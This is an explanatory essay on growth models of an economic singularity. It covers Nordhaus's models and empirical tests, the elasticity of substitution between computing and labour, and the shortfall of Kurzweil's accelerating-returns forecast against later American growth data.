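# Growth models of the technological singularity, and whether observed acceleration fits them

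## What an economic singularity is and how growth is modelled

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology improves so fast that human life changes beyond recognition. In most versions, this happens because machines have overtaken human intelligence and begun to design their own successors. An economic singularity is a point after which economic growth speeds up sharply because of information technology, which is a narrower idea and easier to test. William Nordhaus (2015) found no explicit economic analysis in the standard discussion among computer scientists. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, he therefore built a growth model in which a singularity can happen and looked for signs of one in American data.

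The difference between ordinary growth and a singularity is easiest to see in doubling times. Income per head in the leading economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, according to *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021), a study for the grant-maker then named Open Philanthropy. At that rate income doubles every 35 years, whereas at 20% a year it would double in less than four years.

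### Where the idea came from

The word "singularity" in this sense comes from a secondhand account. In *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could no longer go on in its familiar form. Ulam paraphrased the conversation in one sentence and did not mention computers or economic output in it.

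The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965). In the passage that Nordhaus quotes, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of these activities, such a machine could design a better one. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, making the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

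Good's argument has two gaps. Each improvement might be harder to find than the last, so progress could slow even as the designers get cleverer. The argument is also about intelligence rather than economic output. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of computing and a leading economist, wrote in 1965 that computers would be able to do anything a person can do but would not greatly accelerate productivity growth. Nordhaus thinks Simon was wrong about productivity, because machines that could duplicate human abilities would probably make it grow much faster, but he needed a model to argue this.

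### The parts of a growth model

Output here means gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the goods and services that an economy produces in a year, after removing inflation. Its growth rate is its percentage rise over the year: an economy that goes from 100 to 103 has grown by 3%. A production function is a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a review from the research organisation Epoch AI, use a common one, with these values:

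Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

Y is output, L is labour, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers) and A is the level of technology. Doubling labour and capital together doubles output. Adding capital alone brings diminishing returns, because the same workers have to run more machines. Doubling capital raises output by only 23%, and quadrupling it raises output by 52%.

If firms compete and pay each input what an extra unit of it adds to output, the exponents also equal the inputs' shares of income, called factor shares. Workers receive 70% of income, and the owners of capital receive the other 30%, called the capital share.

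Economists do not observe A directly, so they infer its growth from the output growth that the other inputs leave unexplained, and call the result total factor productivity (TFP) growth. Suppose output grows by 3%, hours worked by 1% and capital by 3%. Labour accounts for 0.7 of a percentage point (0.7 × 1) and capital for 0.9 (0.3 × 3), so TFP growth is the remaining 1.4 points. New inventions can raise this figure, but so can better-run firms or errors in the price statistics.

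Technology can also make a single input more productive. If a new server does the work of two old ones, a firm that replaces its old servers one for one doubles its effective capital without owning more machines. This is called capital-augmenting technical change. If the number of machines grows by 3% a year and their productivity by 10%, effective capital grows by about 13% a year. With a capital share of 30%, that adds 3.9 percentage points to output growth. Nordhaus uses this form for information capital (the computers, communications equipment and software that firms use in production).

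In that example the capital share stays at 30%. Whether it would stay there depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily one input replaces another when relative prices change. Suppose the price of computing falls by 1% relative to wages. If σ is 1.25, firms use 1.25% more computing per hour of labour, so they spend about 0.25% more on computing relative to labour, and computing's share of costs rises slightly. If σ is 0.5, they use only 0.5% more, so spending on computing falls by about 0.5% relative to labour, and its share shrinks even though firms use more of it. If σ is exactly one, as in the formula above, the shares don't change. In Nordhaus's analysis, cheap computing transforms growth if σ is above one, but ends up not mattering if σ is below one.

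A growth model also needs an account of where its inputs come from. Davidson looked at the models economists use to project world output to 2100. Most of them take population from United Nations projections and assume that technology advances at a constant rate. Economists call such inputs exogenous, because their values come from outside the model. Capital is endogenous, because it grows within the model as people reinvest part of each year's output in new machines, which then produce more output. Diminishing returns prevent this reinvestment from sustaining growth on its own, so in the long run income per head grows at the rate the modeller assumed for technology. These models therefore assume steady growth, and their forecasts are weak evidence against a future acceleration.

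Self-reinforcing growth needs a stronger feedback loop. In the models that Erdil and Besiroglu review, AI can do the work of people, so an economy can reinvest its output in more labour (in the form of AI systems) and research, as well as machines. If doubling all the inputs then more than doubles output, each round of reinvestment increases output by a larger proportion than the last.

### Three growth curves

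In growth economics, exponential growth means growth at a constant percentage rate, although in everyday speech "exponential" tends to mean "faster and faster". The leading economies have grown at a roughly constant rate for more than a century. Growth is super-exponential if the percentage rate itself rises over time. Hyperbolic growth is super-exponential growth whose formula reaches infinity at a finite date. The examples below all start at 3% a year, with continuous compounding.

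| | Exponential | Super-exponential, never infinite | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for the growth rate | Stays at 3% | Doubles every ten years | Rises in proportion to output |
| First doubling of output | 23 years | 13.8 years | 16.7 years |
| Second doubling | 23 years | 6.9 years | 8.3 years |
| Third doubling | 23 years | 4.7 years | 4.2 years |
| Fourth doubling | 23 years | 3.5 years | 2.1 years |
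| Growth rate after 30 years | 3% | 24% | 30% |
| Output becomes infinite | Never | Never | After 33 years |

In the hyperbolic column, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 33 years. No economy will produce infinite output, so the formula must stop applying by then. It is hard to tell early on which curve an economy is following. After ten years, an economy that started at 100 stands at 135 on the exponential path, 143 on the hyperbolic path and 154 on the third, and a boom or a deep recession could hide gaps of that size.

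Growth has followed different patterns depending on the series and the period. Davidson contrasts income per head at the frontier, which has grown at a steady 2% a year, with total world output, whose growth rate took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year and only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%.

### How fast is fast enough

Nobody expects to observe infinite growth, so researchers who want a testable claim choose a threshold growth rate, and their thresholds differ. Nordhaus dates the singularity to the time when economic growth crosses 20% a year. Davidson defines explosive growth as a rise of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the total output of all countries. That is roughly ten times the present rate. Davidson (2021) describes this in a shorter summary, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, as a world economy that doubles every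 2–3 years instead of every 20–30.

Erdil and Besiroglu also mean growth about ten times faster than is typical in today's leading economies, but they require world output in a given year to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. If a war cut world output from 100 to 50 and output recovered to 70 the next year, growth would be 40%, well above Davidson's threshold, but it would not meet Erdil and Besiroglu's definition because output would still be below its pre-war level.

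These thresholds are conventions, and nothing special happens in the models at 20% or 30%. Growth of 25% a year would count as a singularity under Nordhaus's definition but not as explosive growth under Davidson's. Growth of 9% in a leading economy, sustained for decades, would be unprecedented in the past 150 years but meet none of the three definitions. A forecaster who rejects "explosive growth" may therefore still expect very unusual growth.

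### Kurzweil's forecast

*The Law of Accelerating Returns*, by the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001), was a bold early attempt to derive economic growth from progress in computing. The law rests on two feedback loops. People use the methods from one stage of technology to build the next, which makes progress exponential. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also put more resources into improving it, which raises the exponential rate. Kurzweil called the result "double" exponential growth, which belongs in the middle column of the table. He stated explicitly that growth rates stay finite, however large they become.

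His main evidence was a plot of 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He extended this pattern to technology in general, where he thought the rate of progress was doubling about every decade, and then to the economy. American labour productivity had grown by 1.6% a year until 1994 and by 2.4% a year after that, reaching 5.3% in one recent quarter, and he read these figures as the start of the steep part of the curve. He expected the economy to grow by more than 3.5% a year, which policymakers then treated as the safe limit, and the underlying growth rate to double roughly every decade. He thought recessions would probably be shallow and short.

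American growth from 2002 to 2024 fell short of the forecast, according to *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), an assessment from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank. Growth passed 3.5% only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, in the rebound from the pandemic recession. Between those years came the deepest recession since the Great Depression. Growth fell even further short of the predicted doubling, which would have taken it from 3.5% in 2001 to 7% in 2011, 14% in 2021 and nearly 20% in 2026. FAI notes that quarterly growth has mostly exceeded 3.5% under the second Trump administration, but even a quarter at an annual rate of 5% would not be unusual for the United States.

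In his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, quoted by FAI, Kurzweil explains the puzzle by arguing that GDP leaves out most of the value of digital products. The computer he used as a student cost $3.1 million in 1963 and counted as $3.1 million of economic activity, while a smartphone hundreds of thousands of times more powerful counts as a few hundred dollars. The argument has some merit as a point about welfare, but it does little to defend the forecast, because the 3.5% referred to growth as official statistics measure it, and Kurzweil had already complained in 2001 that those statistics understated progress. FAI adds that gains that never become taxable transactions cannot pay down a government's debts. It also offers another explanation of the puzzle, which is that people value each further tenfold improvement in computing less than the last.

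### Four things called acceleration

Kurzweil's premise held up much better than his conclusion. Computing became cheaper at an average rate of 53% a year between 1940 and 2012, on Nordhaus's figures, with no matching surge in output. Writers use "acceleration" for at least four developments, any of which can happen without the others. These are cheaper computing (a fall in the price of a standard calculation), better AI (programs that can do more tasks or harder ones), a larger software share (software makes up more of the value of some stated total, such as all private capital), and faster output growth (a rise in the growth rate of GDP).

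The price of computing can fall for years without any progress in AI, because someone still has to work out how to turn faster computing into intelligence. A lower price can also reduce computing's share of spending. That share depends on price times quantity, and when σ is below one, the price falls faster than the quantity rises.

AI can improve without cheaper hardware if researchers find better algorithms or developers buy more chips. AI might even hold back economic output for a time. FAI cites research suggesting that better video games and recreational computing reduced young men's labour supply, and it describes a scenario in which AI does the same on a larger scale, with people happier in virtual worlds but producing less that others would pay for.

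The software share is a ratio, so it can rise because firms buy more software or because they build fewer factories. According to Nordhaus, software's share of private capital in the United States more than doubled between 1990 and 2012, from 0.7% to 1.6%. American growth showed no lasting acceleration over that period. Output growth can also rise without computers. On the estimates that Davidson uses, world growth first exceeded 3% a year shortly after 1900, decades before the first electronic computers.

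A theory of the economic singularity therefore has to explain the links, and the link between computing and output is the hardest to explain. As Nordhaus points out, consumers cannot eat what appears on their iPhone screens. Most production still takes labour, energy and natural resources as well as information.

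## Nordhaus's model of cheap computing and growth

Nordhaus uses two models to work out how cheap computing affects growth. In one, consumers choose between information goods and all other goods, and in the other, firms choose between information capital and labour. The results of both depend on σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two options, but only the model of firms can produce a singularity.

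### The demand side: what consumers buy

The first model has two goods, which Nordhaus calls information and handicrafts. Both come from a single input, which we can think of as hours of work. Productivity rises at a rate h₁ in information and h₂ in handicrafts. Competition keeps prices in line with costs, so information becomes cheaper relative to handicrafts at h₁ − h₂ a year. Consumers then raise their purchases of information, relative to handicrafts, at σ × (h₁ − h₂). Spending is price times quantity, so the ratio of the two spending shares changes at

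σ(h₁ − h₂) − (h₁ − h₂) = (σ − 1)(h₁ − h₂)

Nordhaus uses computers as an example. Their price had been falling by about 10% a year relative to other consumer goods, and they made up about 2.0% of consumption in 2000. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between computers and other goods, is 1.25, the ratio of spending on computers to spending on other goods rises by 0.25 × 10% = 2.5% a year. This takes computers' share of consumption to 2.6% after a decade, which Nordhaus notes almost exactly matches what happened.

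The effect on growth is small. Total consumption grows at the average of h₁ and h₂, weighted by spending shares. A good with a 2.0% share and 10% productivity growth adds 0.20 percentage points to annual growth, and 0.26 at a 2.6% share. At this pace, information would take about 156 years to reach half of all spending. Consumption would then be growing at 5% a year if handicraft productivity stayed constant.

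If σ is below one, handicrafts instead take a growing share of consumers' budgets, and overall growth falls towards the growth rate of handicrafts. Economists call this drag the Baumol effect, or Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. Nordhaus calls the opposite case, with σ above one, "growth euphoria". He found a slight drag in American consumption data, of about 0.1 percentage points a year.

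Even in the euphoric case, consumption grows no faster than h₁ (10% a year in the example), the rate it reaches once consumers spend nearly everything on information. Nordhaus listed this case as a "demand-side Singularity" in 2015, but he wrote in his January 2017 revision that easy substitution by consumers cannot lead to one.

### The supply side: what firms use

In the second model, the economy makes a single good, which people can either consume or turn into more information capital:

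Y = F(AK, L)

K is the quantity of information capital and A is its productivity, so AK is effective capital. A grows at a constant rate h. L is labour, although Nordhaus folds every other input into it as well. People save a fixed fraction s of output and invest it, and a fraction δ of the capital wears out each year, so K grows at sY/K − δ. Output growth is then a weighted average:

growth of Y = α × (h + growth of K) + (1 − α) × growth of L

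The weight α is the percentage by which output rises when effective capital rises by 1%. If firms compete, α equals capital's share of income. If labour is constant and h is 10%, output growth depends on how α changes as effective capital grows.

When σ is one, α is constant. Output and capital eventually grow at the same steady rate, αh/(1 − α), which is 4.3% a year if α is 30% and about 0.5% if α is 5%.

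If σ is below one, α shrinks towards zero. Growth per head eventually stops, however fast computers improve, because labour limits output. Suppose information capital earns 5% of income and σ is 0.5. Infinitely powerful computers would then raise the output of the same workforce by only about 5%.

With σ above one, α rises towards one. Labour matters less and less, and output becomes proportional to AK, so it grows at h plus the growth rate of capital. Capital growth itself speeds up, because machines are built from the economy's own output. A machine always costs the same amount of output to build, while the work it does doubles about every seven years. Suppose people save 20% of output, a machine produces half its own cost each year, and nothing wears out. Capital then grows by 10% a year and output by 20%. Once A has doubled, the same saving rate raises capital growth to 20% and output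 growth to 30%. Two more doublings of A bring output growth to 50% and then 90%. Growth has no upper limit because the economy uses ever better machines to build ever more of them. The demand side lacks this loop because hours of work are not made from output.

This makes growth super-exponential but not hyperbolic, as in Kurzweil's forecast. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post on the paper, notes that, oddly, growth accelerates although the rate of innovation never changes. A improves by the same 10% every year, and growth accelerates because the economy shifts towards the improving input and reinvests the proceeds.

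The result depends on two assumptions that *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) identifies when comparing Nordhaus's model with its own. The growth of A is set outside his model, and labour and capital are gross substitutes (σ is above one). In the newer model, data accumulate within the economy, and output can become infinite at a finite date even if the returns to data diminish steeply. Nordhaus's assumption about A is more cautious in one respect, since richer societies do no extra research in his model, but it also leaves out the possibility that improvements become harder to find.

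Including energy and materials in L raises another difficulty, because the model then lets computers replace them too. Nordhaus replies that production can come to need far fewer resources. ENIAC, an early electronic computer, needed about 55 watts for each operation per second, whereas a modern desktop needs about 75 watts for ten trillion operations per second. But this gain is in computation, and the energy needed to make steel or move freight has not fallen comparably.

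### The 70-year simulation and its wages

To estimate how soon a singularity might arrive, Nordhaus ran the supply-side model with constant labour, capital improving by 10% a year and σ at 1.25. Output growth stays unremarkable for decades, then exceeds 200% a year, the top of his chart, after about 70 years. It passes 20% a year, his threshold for a singularity, at about the time capital's share of income passes 80%. By the growth formula, effective capital must be growing by 25% a year at that point, since 0.8 × 25% = 20%. If capital grows more slowly, reaching the threshold takes much longer.

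Wages rise too, which Nordhaus found surprising. By year 80 they are growing by 200% a year, although workers' share of income approaches zero. Extra capital makes an hour of work more productive as long as machines are an imperfect substitute for it. With constant labour, wages grow at the growth rate of output divided by σ, so when σ is 1.25 they grow four-fifths as fast as output.

This depends on treating labour as a single input. Nordhaus also considers an economy in which computers are a perfect substitute for unskilled workers but a good, imperfect one for skilled workers. The unskilled wage then falls in proportion to the price of computing, while the skilled wage rises rapidly. He compares unskilled workers to the "lightning calculators" of the nineteenth century, who were prized for adding columns of figures quickly until mechanical calculators ended demand for them. He adds that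 skilled workers might turn out to be the replaceable ones.

### How cheap computing can coexist with slow growth

Even if σ is above one, economic growth can stay slow while computing costs fall and the software share grows, because information capital starts with a small share of income and that share rises slowly.

The time capital's share of income takes to rise depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, and on how fast effective capital per worker grows. When effective capital per worker rises by 1%, its price relative to labour must fall by (1/σ)% before firms will use the extra amount. Capital's income relative to labour's therefore rises by (1 − 1/σ)%, or ((σ − 1)/σ)%. This ratio of incomes is the odds of the capital share, so a 5% share means odds of 5 to 95 and an 80% share means odds of 80 to 20. The odds grow at (σ − 1)/σ times the growth rate of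 effective capital per worker, and they must multiply by 76 for the share to rise from 5% to 80%.

| σ | Years from 5% to 80% if effective capital per worker grows by 10% a year | If it grows by 15% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | Never (share falls to about 1% in 50 years) | Never |
| 1 | Never (share stays at 5%) | Never |
| 1.1 | 476 | 318 |
| 1.25 | 217 | 144 |
| 1.5 | 130 | 87 |
| 2 | 87 | 58 |
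| 3 | 65 | 43 |

The 10% column includes only the yearly improvement in Nordhaus's simulation, and the 15% column adds a 5% yearly rise in the number of machines. Both are approximations, because in the full model capital grows slowly at first and faster later.

Even if effective capital grows by 15% a year, the wait with σ at 1.25 is twice Nordhaus's 70 years, so his path must begin with a much larger share for information capital. Seventy years of such growth multiply the odds by about eight, so a share that ends at 80% must have started at about 33%. With growth of only 10% a year, it must have started at about 50%. (If the share reaches 80% before year 70, it must have started higher still.) Information capital earns far less than this. Jerbashian (2024), in *On the Elasticity of Substitution between Labor and ICT and IP Capital*, puts the income share of all American capital in 2020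 at 38.5%, which is roughly the share that information capital alone would need at the start of the 70 years. Computers and communications equipment (ICT) earned 1.3%, and intellectual property, which includes software, research and organisational know-how, earned 8.6%.

The early acceleration would be very hard to notice. If information capital has a 5% share and its effective stock grows by 10% a year, it adds half a percentage point to growth. If σ is 1.25, its share reaches 7.3% after 20 years and it adds 0.73 of a point. Growth in an economy heading for a singularity would have risen by less than a quarter of a point in two decades, which a recession or a revision of the price statistics could easily hide. Slow growth today is therefore weak evidence against σ being above one, though it counts against a singularity within a few decades.

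The reason to use 10%, even though the price of a calculation fell by 53% a year, is that firms buy working systems, whose usefulness need not rise in line with raw speed. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) measured how more computing power improved results in five applications, including weather forecasting, protein folding and chess. Ten times more computing power improved three-day temperature forecasts by a third of a degree, raised the accuracy of simulated proteins by 6.7 points on a 100-point scale, and added 242 points to a chess program's Elo rating. They conclude that exponential growth in computing power produces only linear gains.

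I would not lean on this too heavily in the case of chess, because the conclusion depends on the yardstick.

Elo ratings are logarithmic, so every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten. Tenfold computing adds 242 points, which multiplies the odds by about four. Growth models normally assume this kind of relationship. The diminishing returns look more real for temperature forecasts, although the value of a third of a degree depends on who is using the forecast.

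### Why software's share can rise while that of computers falls

Computers fell from 0.7% to 0.5% of American private capital between 1990 and 2012, while software's share more than doubled. Nordhaus reports that the real stock of computers, adjusted for quality, still grew 6.3% a year faster than output between 2000 and 2012. But he estimates the elasticity of substitution (σ) between computers and other capital at only 0.60 for 2000–15, so falling computer prices reduced computers' share. His estimate for software is 1.25, so a lower price raised its share.

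Computers and software also work together. When servers get cheaper, a firm has more use for programs to run on them and can spend the savings on software. Jerbashian estimates σ between ICT equipment and intellectual property at 0.96 in nine euro-area countries, which makes them complements, but only just. Because σ is so close to one, the estimates are consistent with the large fall in ICT's share only if ICT improves very rapidly (at a continuous rate of about 73% a year) while intellectual property gets worse by 11% a year. Jerbashian acknowledges that standard theory does not easily explain this decline in intellectual property.

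A rising software share is therefore poor evidence that software replaces workers easily. In the same European data, the income share of intellectual property rose from 3.6% to 5.1% between 1996 and 2020, while its price fell by only 0.3% a year relative to the price of output. A price fall that small could have caused the rise only if σ were far above the usual estimates. Firms probably found new uses for software and research, which would raise the share whatever the value of σ.

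Growth looks slower when hardware and software are counted together. In the United States, ICT and intellectual property together earned 9.5% of income in 1997 and 9.9% in 2020. The odds of their combined share rose by about 0.2% a year, compared with the 2% or 3% a year used for the σ = 1.25 row of the table.

Separating substitution from other causes requires data on prices as well as shares. In *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) propose tracking the share of income that AI capital earns and the rate at which its rental price changes. They warn that cloud services distort both measures by making it unclear which spending counts as capital investment.

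### Estimates of σ

*Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021) has the largest collection of estimates of substitution between labor and capital as a whole, with 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Aum and Shin, 2024), which shares its title with another paper, uses data on Korean firms and their establishments to estimate substitution separately for software and equipment.

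| Inputs compared | Source | Data | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All capital and labour | Gechert and colleagues | 121 studies | 0.9 on average, 0.3 after corrections |
| All capital and labour | Nordhaus | US business, 1948–2014 | 1.08, or 0.66 with a technology trend |
| ICT with intellectual property, and labour | Jerbashian | Nine euro-area countries, 1996–2020 | 1.19 |
| ICT with intellectual property, and labour | Jerbashian | United States, 1997–2020 | 1.71 |
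| Traditional capital and labour | Jerbashian | Nine euro-area countries, 1996–2020 | 0.75 |
| Equipment and labour | Aum and Shin | Korean firms | 0.6 |
| Software and labour | Aum and Shin | Korean firms | 1.6 |

Part of the disagreement comes from what gets published. A study with noisy data can reach a statistically significant result only if its estimate is large, so a preference for significant results pushes the published average up. Correcting for this lowers the mean estimate of σ from 0.9 to 0.5. Gechert and colleagues lower it further to 0.3, with an upper bound of 0.6, by favouring studies that compare industries instead of countries and that use information on what capital costs and earns. They acknowledge that the choice of best methods is subjective, but their evidence counts against any argument that requires σ above one for capital in general.

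A second problem is that capital's share can rise as capital accumulates either because firms can easily replace workers with capital or because technology is shifting towards capital for other reasons. Nordhaus estimates an elasticity of substitution of 1.08 when he rules out a steady technological shift and 0.66 when he allows for one. He concludes that "the data speak softly if at all" on this crucial parameter.

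Neither figure necessarily applies to computers, because most capital is buildings and ordinary machinery. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) makes this objection to using total capital to learn about AI. Jerbashian's results also depend heavily on how capital is grouped. His separate estimates for each type of capital imply a σ above one for capital as a whole, but his direct estimate from the same database is below one.

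Machines and workers may also be hard to swap within a single firm, while the economy as a whole substitutes more easily because customers move to firms that use more capital. Aum and Shin find that customers move in this way towards firms that use software intensively. They attribute two-thirds of the fall in Korean workers' share of income between 1990 and 2018 to software, partly through this shift between firms and partly through substitution within them. Ease of substitution also depends on workers' skills. Using data from rich countries, *ICT Capital-Skill Complementarity and Wage Inequality* (2019) finds that ICT equipment is much more complementary to skilled than to unskilled labour.

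Some of the estimates are fragile. Jerbashian's American figure rests on 24 yearly observations and is sensitive to the calculation's starting values. Nordhaus's method for separate types of capital attributes every change in a share to prices, and it yields a σ of 387 for research and development in 1989–2000. For AI research, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates σ between computing power and researchers from 27 observations. The estimate is 2.58 when computing power is measured as total research computing, and about zero when it is measured as the number of experiments near the size of the largest models.

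The evidence for σ above one is strongest for software, where Nordhaus, Jerbashian, and Aum and Shin all find support for it in different data. It is much weaker for hardware. This is a problem for the supply-side singularity, which needs a single input that improves rapidly and replaces labour easily. In Jerbashian's European data, the price of ICT equipment fell by 4.6% a year relative to output, while that of intellectual property fell by only 0.3%. Hardware has improved rapidly, but software seems to be the easier substitute for labour. AI could combine the two properties if it made software that does people's work as cheap to produce as computing has become, but these estimates use data that end in 2020 or earlier, so they cannot show whether it will.

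## Nordhaus's tests and the challenge they set

In his 2015 working paper, Nordhaus derived seven predictions from his two models and compared them with American data, most of which ended between 2012 and 2014. One prediction is about what consumers buy, and six are about production. Five of the seven failed. The two that held were that capital's share of income would rise and that information capital's share of the capital stock would rise. He estimated from these two that the singularity was about a century away, but he called this conclusion tentative and suggested that people concerned about a singularity rerun the tests as new data arrived.

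### The demand-side test

Cheap computing can speed up growth through demand only if people spend a rising share of their budgets on the goods that are getting cheaper fastest. Nordhaus tested this on 89 categories of American consumption, with data going back to 1929. He used a regression to fit a line relating the change in spending on each category to the change in its relative price. The slope of that line is roughly 1 − σ. If the slope is positive, a category's share of spending falls when its relative price falls, and σ is below one.

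Pooling all the periods since 1929 gives a slope of 0.19, or a σ of about 0.8. But the slope varies widely between periods: it is 0.90 for 1948–69 and −0.17 for 1990–2013. The 1990–2013 slope implies a σ of about 1.2, which is high enough for growth euphoria. However, a slope that far from zero would turn up about 12% of the time even if prices had no effect on spending shares, and Nordhaus counted the test as negative.

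He also looked at six categories of information goods and services. All six became cheaper between 1990 and 2012, but their shares of spending rose for three and fell for three. Information equipment became 21.1% cheaper each year, and its share rose by 4.7% a year. Internet access became only 5.4% cheaper each year, yet its share rose by 24.7% a year. Falling prices cannot explain that difference. Internet access was new, and spending on it would probably have risen sharply even at a constant price.

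The slight drag on consumption growth that Nordhaus found comes mostly from petrol. In a dozen well-measured industries, the drag is 0.098 points with petrol included and 0.015 points without it. When petrol prices rise, drivers cannot quickly cut back and so spend more of their income on it, which means the drag has more to do with oil prices than with computing.

### The six supply-side tests

| Prediction | American data | Result |
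|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | TFP grew by 1.3% a year in 1949–2014, slightly more slowly after 1990 than before | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises towards 100% | It rose by about 0.2 points a year after 1990 and 0.47 points a year after 2000 | Positive |
| Capital goods become cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | Their relative price fell by 1.4% a year in 1960–90, 1.5% in 1990–2000 and 0.5% in 2000–12 | Negative |
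| Capital, adjusted for quality, grows ever faster than output | The ratio of capital to output fell by 0.5%, 1.2% and 0.2% a year in the same three periods | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Software rose from 0 to 1.6% of private capital between 1960 and 2012 | Positive |
| Wages grow faster | Real hourly pay grew by 1.8% a year in 1960–90, 2.0% in 1990–2000 and 1.1% in 2000–13 | Negative |

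The negative results are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because several of the tests overlap. Wages tend to follow productivity, so when one slows, the test based on the other usually fails too. The third and fourth tests both depend on the price of capital goods. If that price falls slowly, a given amount of investment buys few extra machines, and the capital stock is unlikely to grow much faster than output.

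The productivity test is also weak at this stage, because the early acceleration in Nordhaus's model is so small that the business cycle could hide it. He adds that faster productivity growth could come from many sources besides information technology, so a positive result would not have proved much either.

The two positive results should be read just as cautiously. Nordhaus counts all income other than employees' pay as capital income, including housing rents, depreciation and the earnings of the self-employed. Some economists attribute much of the recent rise in capital's share of income to housing or measurement error, so he treats his figures as an upper bound. He also says that nobody understands the rise well enough to link it to information capital.

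His own model gives a further reason for doubt. With a constant σ, capital's share of income is proportional to

(AK/Y)^((σ − 1)/σ)

where AK/Y is effective capital relative to output. When σ is above one, the share can rise only if this ratio rises. With σ at 1.25 the exponent is 0.2, so effective capital would have to almost double relative to output to lift the share from 35% to 40%. According to the fourth test, quality-adjusted capital actually fell slightly relative to output between 2000 and 2012, while the share rose by several points. Unless official statistics miss most of the improvement in capital goods, the rise in capital's share came from something other than the mechanism in the model, and it should not count as support for it.

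In the fifth test, not all kinds of information capital increased their share of private capital. Intellectual property, which includes software and research, rose from 2.8% in 1960 to 4.6% in 1990 and 6.4% in 2012. In the same years, information-processing equipment rose from 1.8% to 4.5% and then fell to 3.7%. Computers, the part of that equipment with the fastest-falling price, lost share after 1990, which is the opposite of what a supply-side singularity requires.

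### How two trends became a century

To get a date from the positive results, Nordhaus calculated when American shares would reach his simulation's 80% threshold if recent trends continued.

Nordhaus projected capital's share of income in a straight line. At 0.47 points a year, the share would take 85 years to rise from about 40% to 80%, which fits his date of 2100, give or take 20 years. (His summary table rounds the 85 years up to 100.) The result depends on the trend's starting year more than his 20-year margin allows for. At the 0.2 points a year recorded since 1990, the same rise would take about 200 years.

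Nordhaus projected information capital's share of the capital stock forward at its 1960–2012 growth rate and found that it would not reach 80% within a century. The 80% threshold fits this series poorly, because in the simulation it is a share of income, not of the value of all capital. The first projection has a similar flaw, because its 40% starting point includes houses and factories, while in the model information capital's share alone has to reach 80%.

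A straight line also has the wrong shape, because a share in the model follows an S-curve. It rises slowly while it is small, fastest near 50%, and slowly again as it approaches 100%. If σ and the growth of effective capital per worker are both constant, the odds of the share grow at a steady percentage rate, as in the previous section. The table below compares three extrapolations of the same data, with the waits rounded to the nearest five years.

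| Share | Trend used | Years to 80%, straight line | Years to 80%, constant percentage growth | Years to 80%, constant growth of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All capital, share of income | 40%, rising by 0.47 points a year | 85 | 60 | 90 |
| Information-processing equipment and intellectual property, share of private capital | 4.6% in 1960, 10.1% in 2012 | 660 | 135 | 220 |
| Software, share of private capital | 0.7% in 1990, 1.6% in 2012 | 1,915 | 105 | 145 |

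For all capital the choice makes little difference, because a share of 40% is already on the steep part of the S-curve. For software it changes the wait from about a century to almost two millennia. Even the waits in the last column are probably too long if the model is right, because effective capital grows ever faster as the singularity approaches. But the trends may not continue, since a new product can raise its share for a while without replacing any labour.

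"A century or more" is therefore a loose summary of when a singularity would arrive if the trends of those decades continued. It does not rule out an earlier singularity that begins with a break in those trends, which is what most people who expect one soon have in mind.

### The revised list of indicators

By January 2017, Nordhaus had replaced two of the six supply-side tests. Tests for an elasticity of substitution above one and for unmeasured productivity gains took the place of those for falling capital-goods prices and faster wage growth. He judged the elasticity test ambiguous and the productivity test negative. That left two weak positives out of six, so his overall verdict did not change.

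The version Nordhaus published in 2021 uses the same six indicators, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a monthly tracker that builds on them. The tracker keeps three: productivity growth, capital's share of income and information capital's share of the capital stock. Its researchers left out the elasticity because timely, consistent estimates are hard to maintain, and unmeasured productivity because it has no regular data source yet.

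They dropped the capital-output ratio because it might move either way. The ratio could rise at first, if some kinds of capital multiply before automation raises output much. It would fall later, as each unit of capital produces more and more output. Nordhaus's equations support this, because output becomes proportional to AK near the singularity, so quality-adjusted capital stops rising relative to output. The number of machines per unit of output falls by 10% a year, because each machine becomes 10% more productive. A rising ratio is therefore a sign of the early stages only, and an economy very close to a singularity would fail the test.

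### Whether official statistics miss the gains

Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, argued in 2015 that productivity was growing very fast in Silicon Valley and that economists had no good way to measure it. If he was right, bad data alone explains some of the failed tests. Nordhaus replied that the problem mainly affects the tests of productivity and wages. The tests based on capital-goods prices and the capital-output ratio suffer less, since errors in the price of capital and the price of output partly cancel. The two share tests use current dollar values, so errors in price indexes barely affect them.

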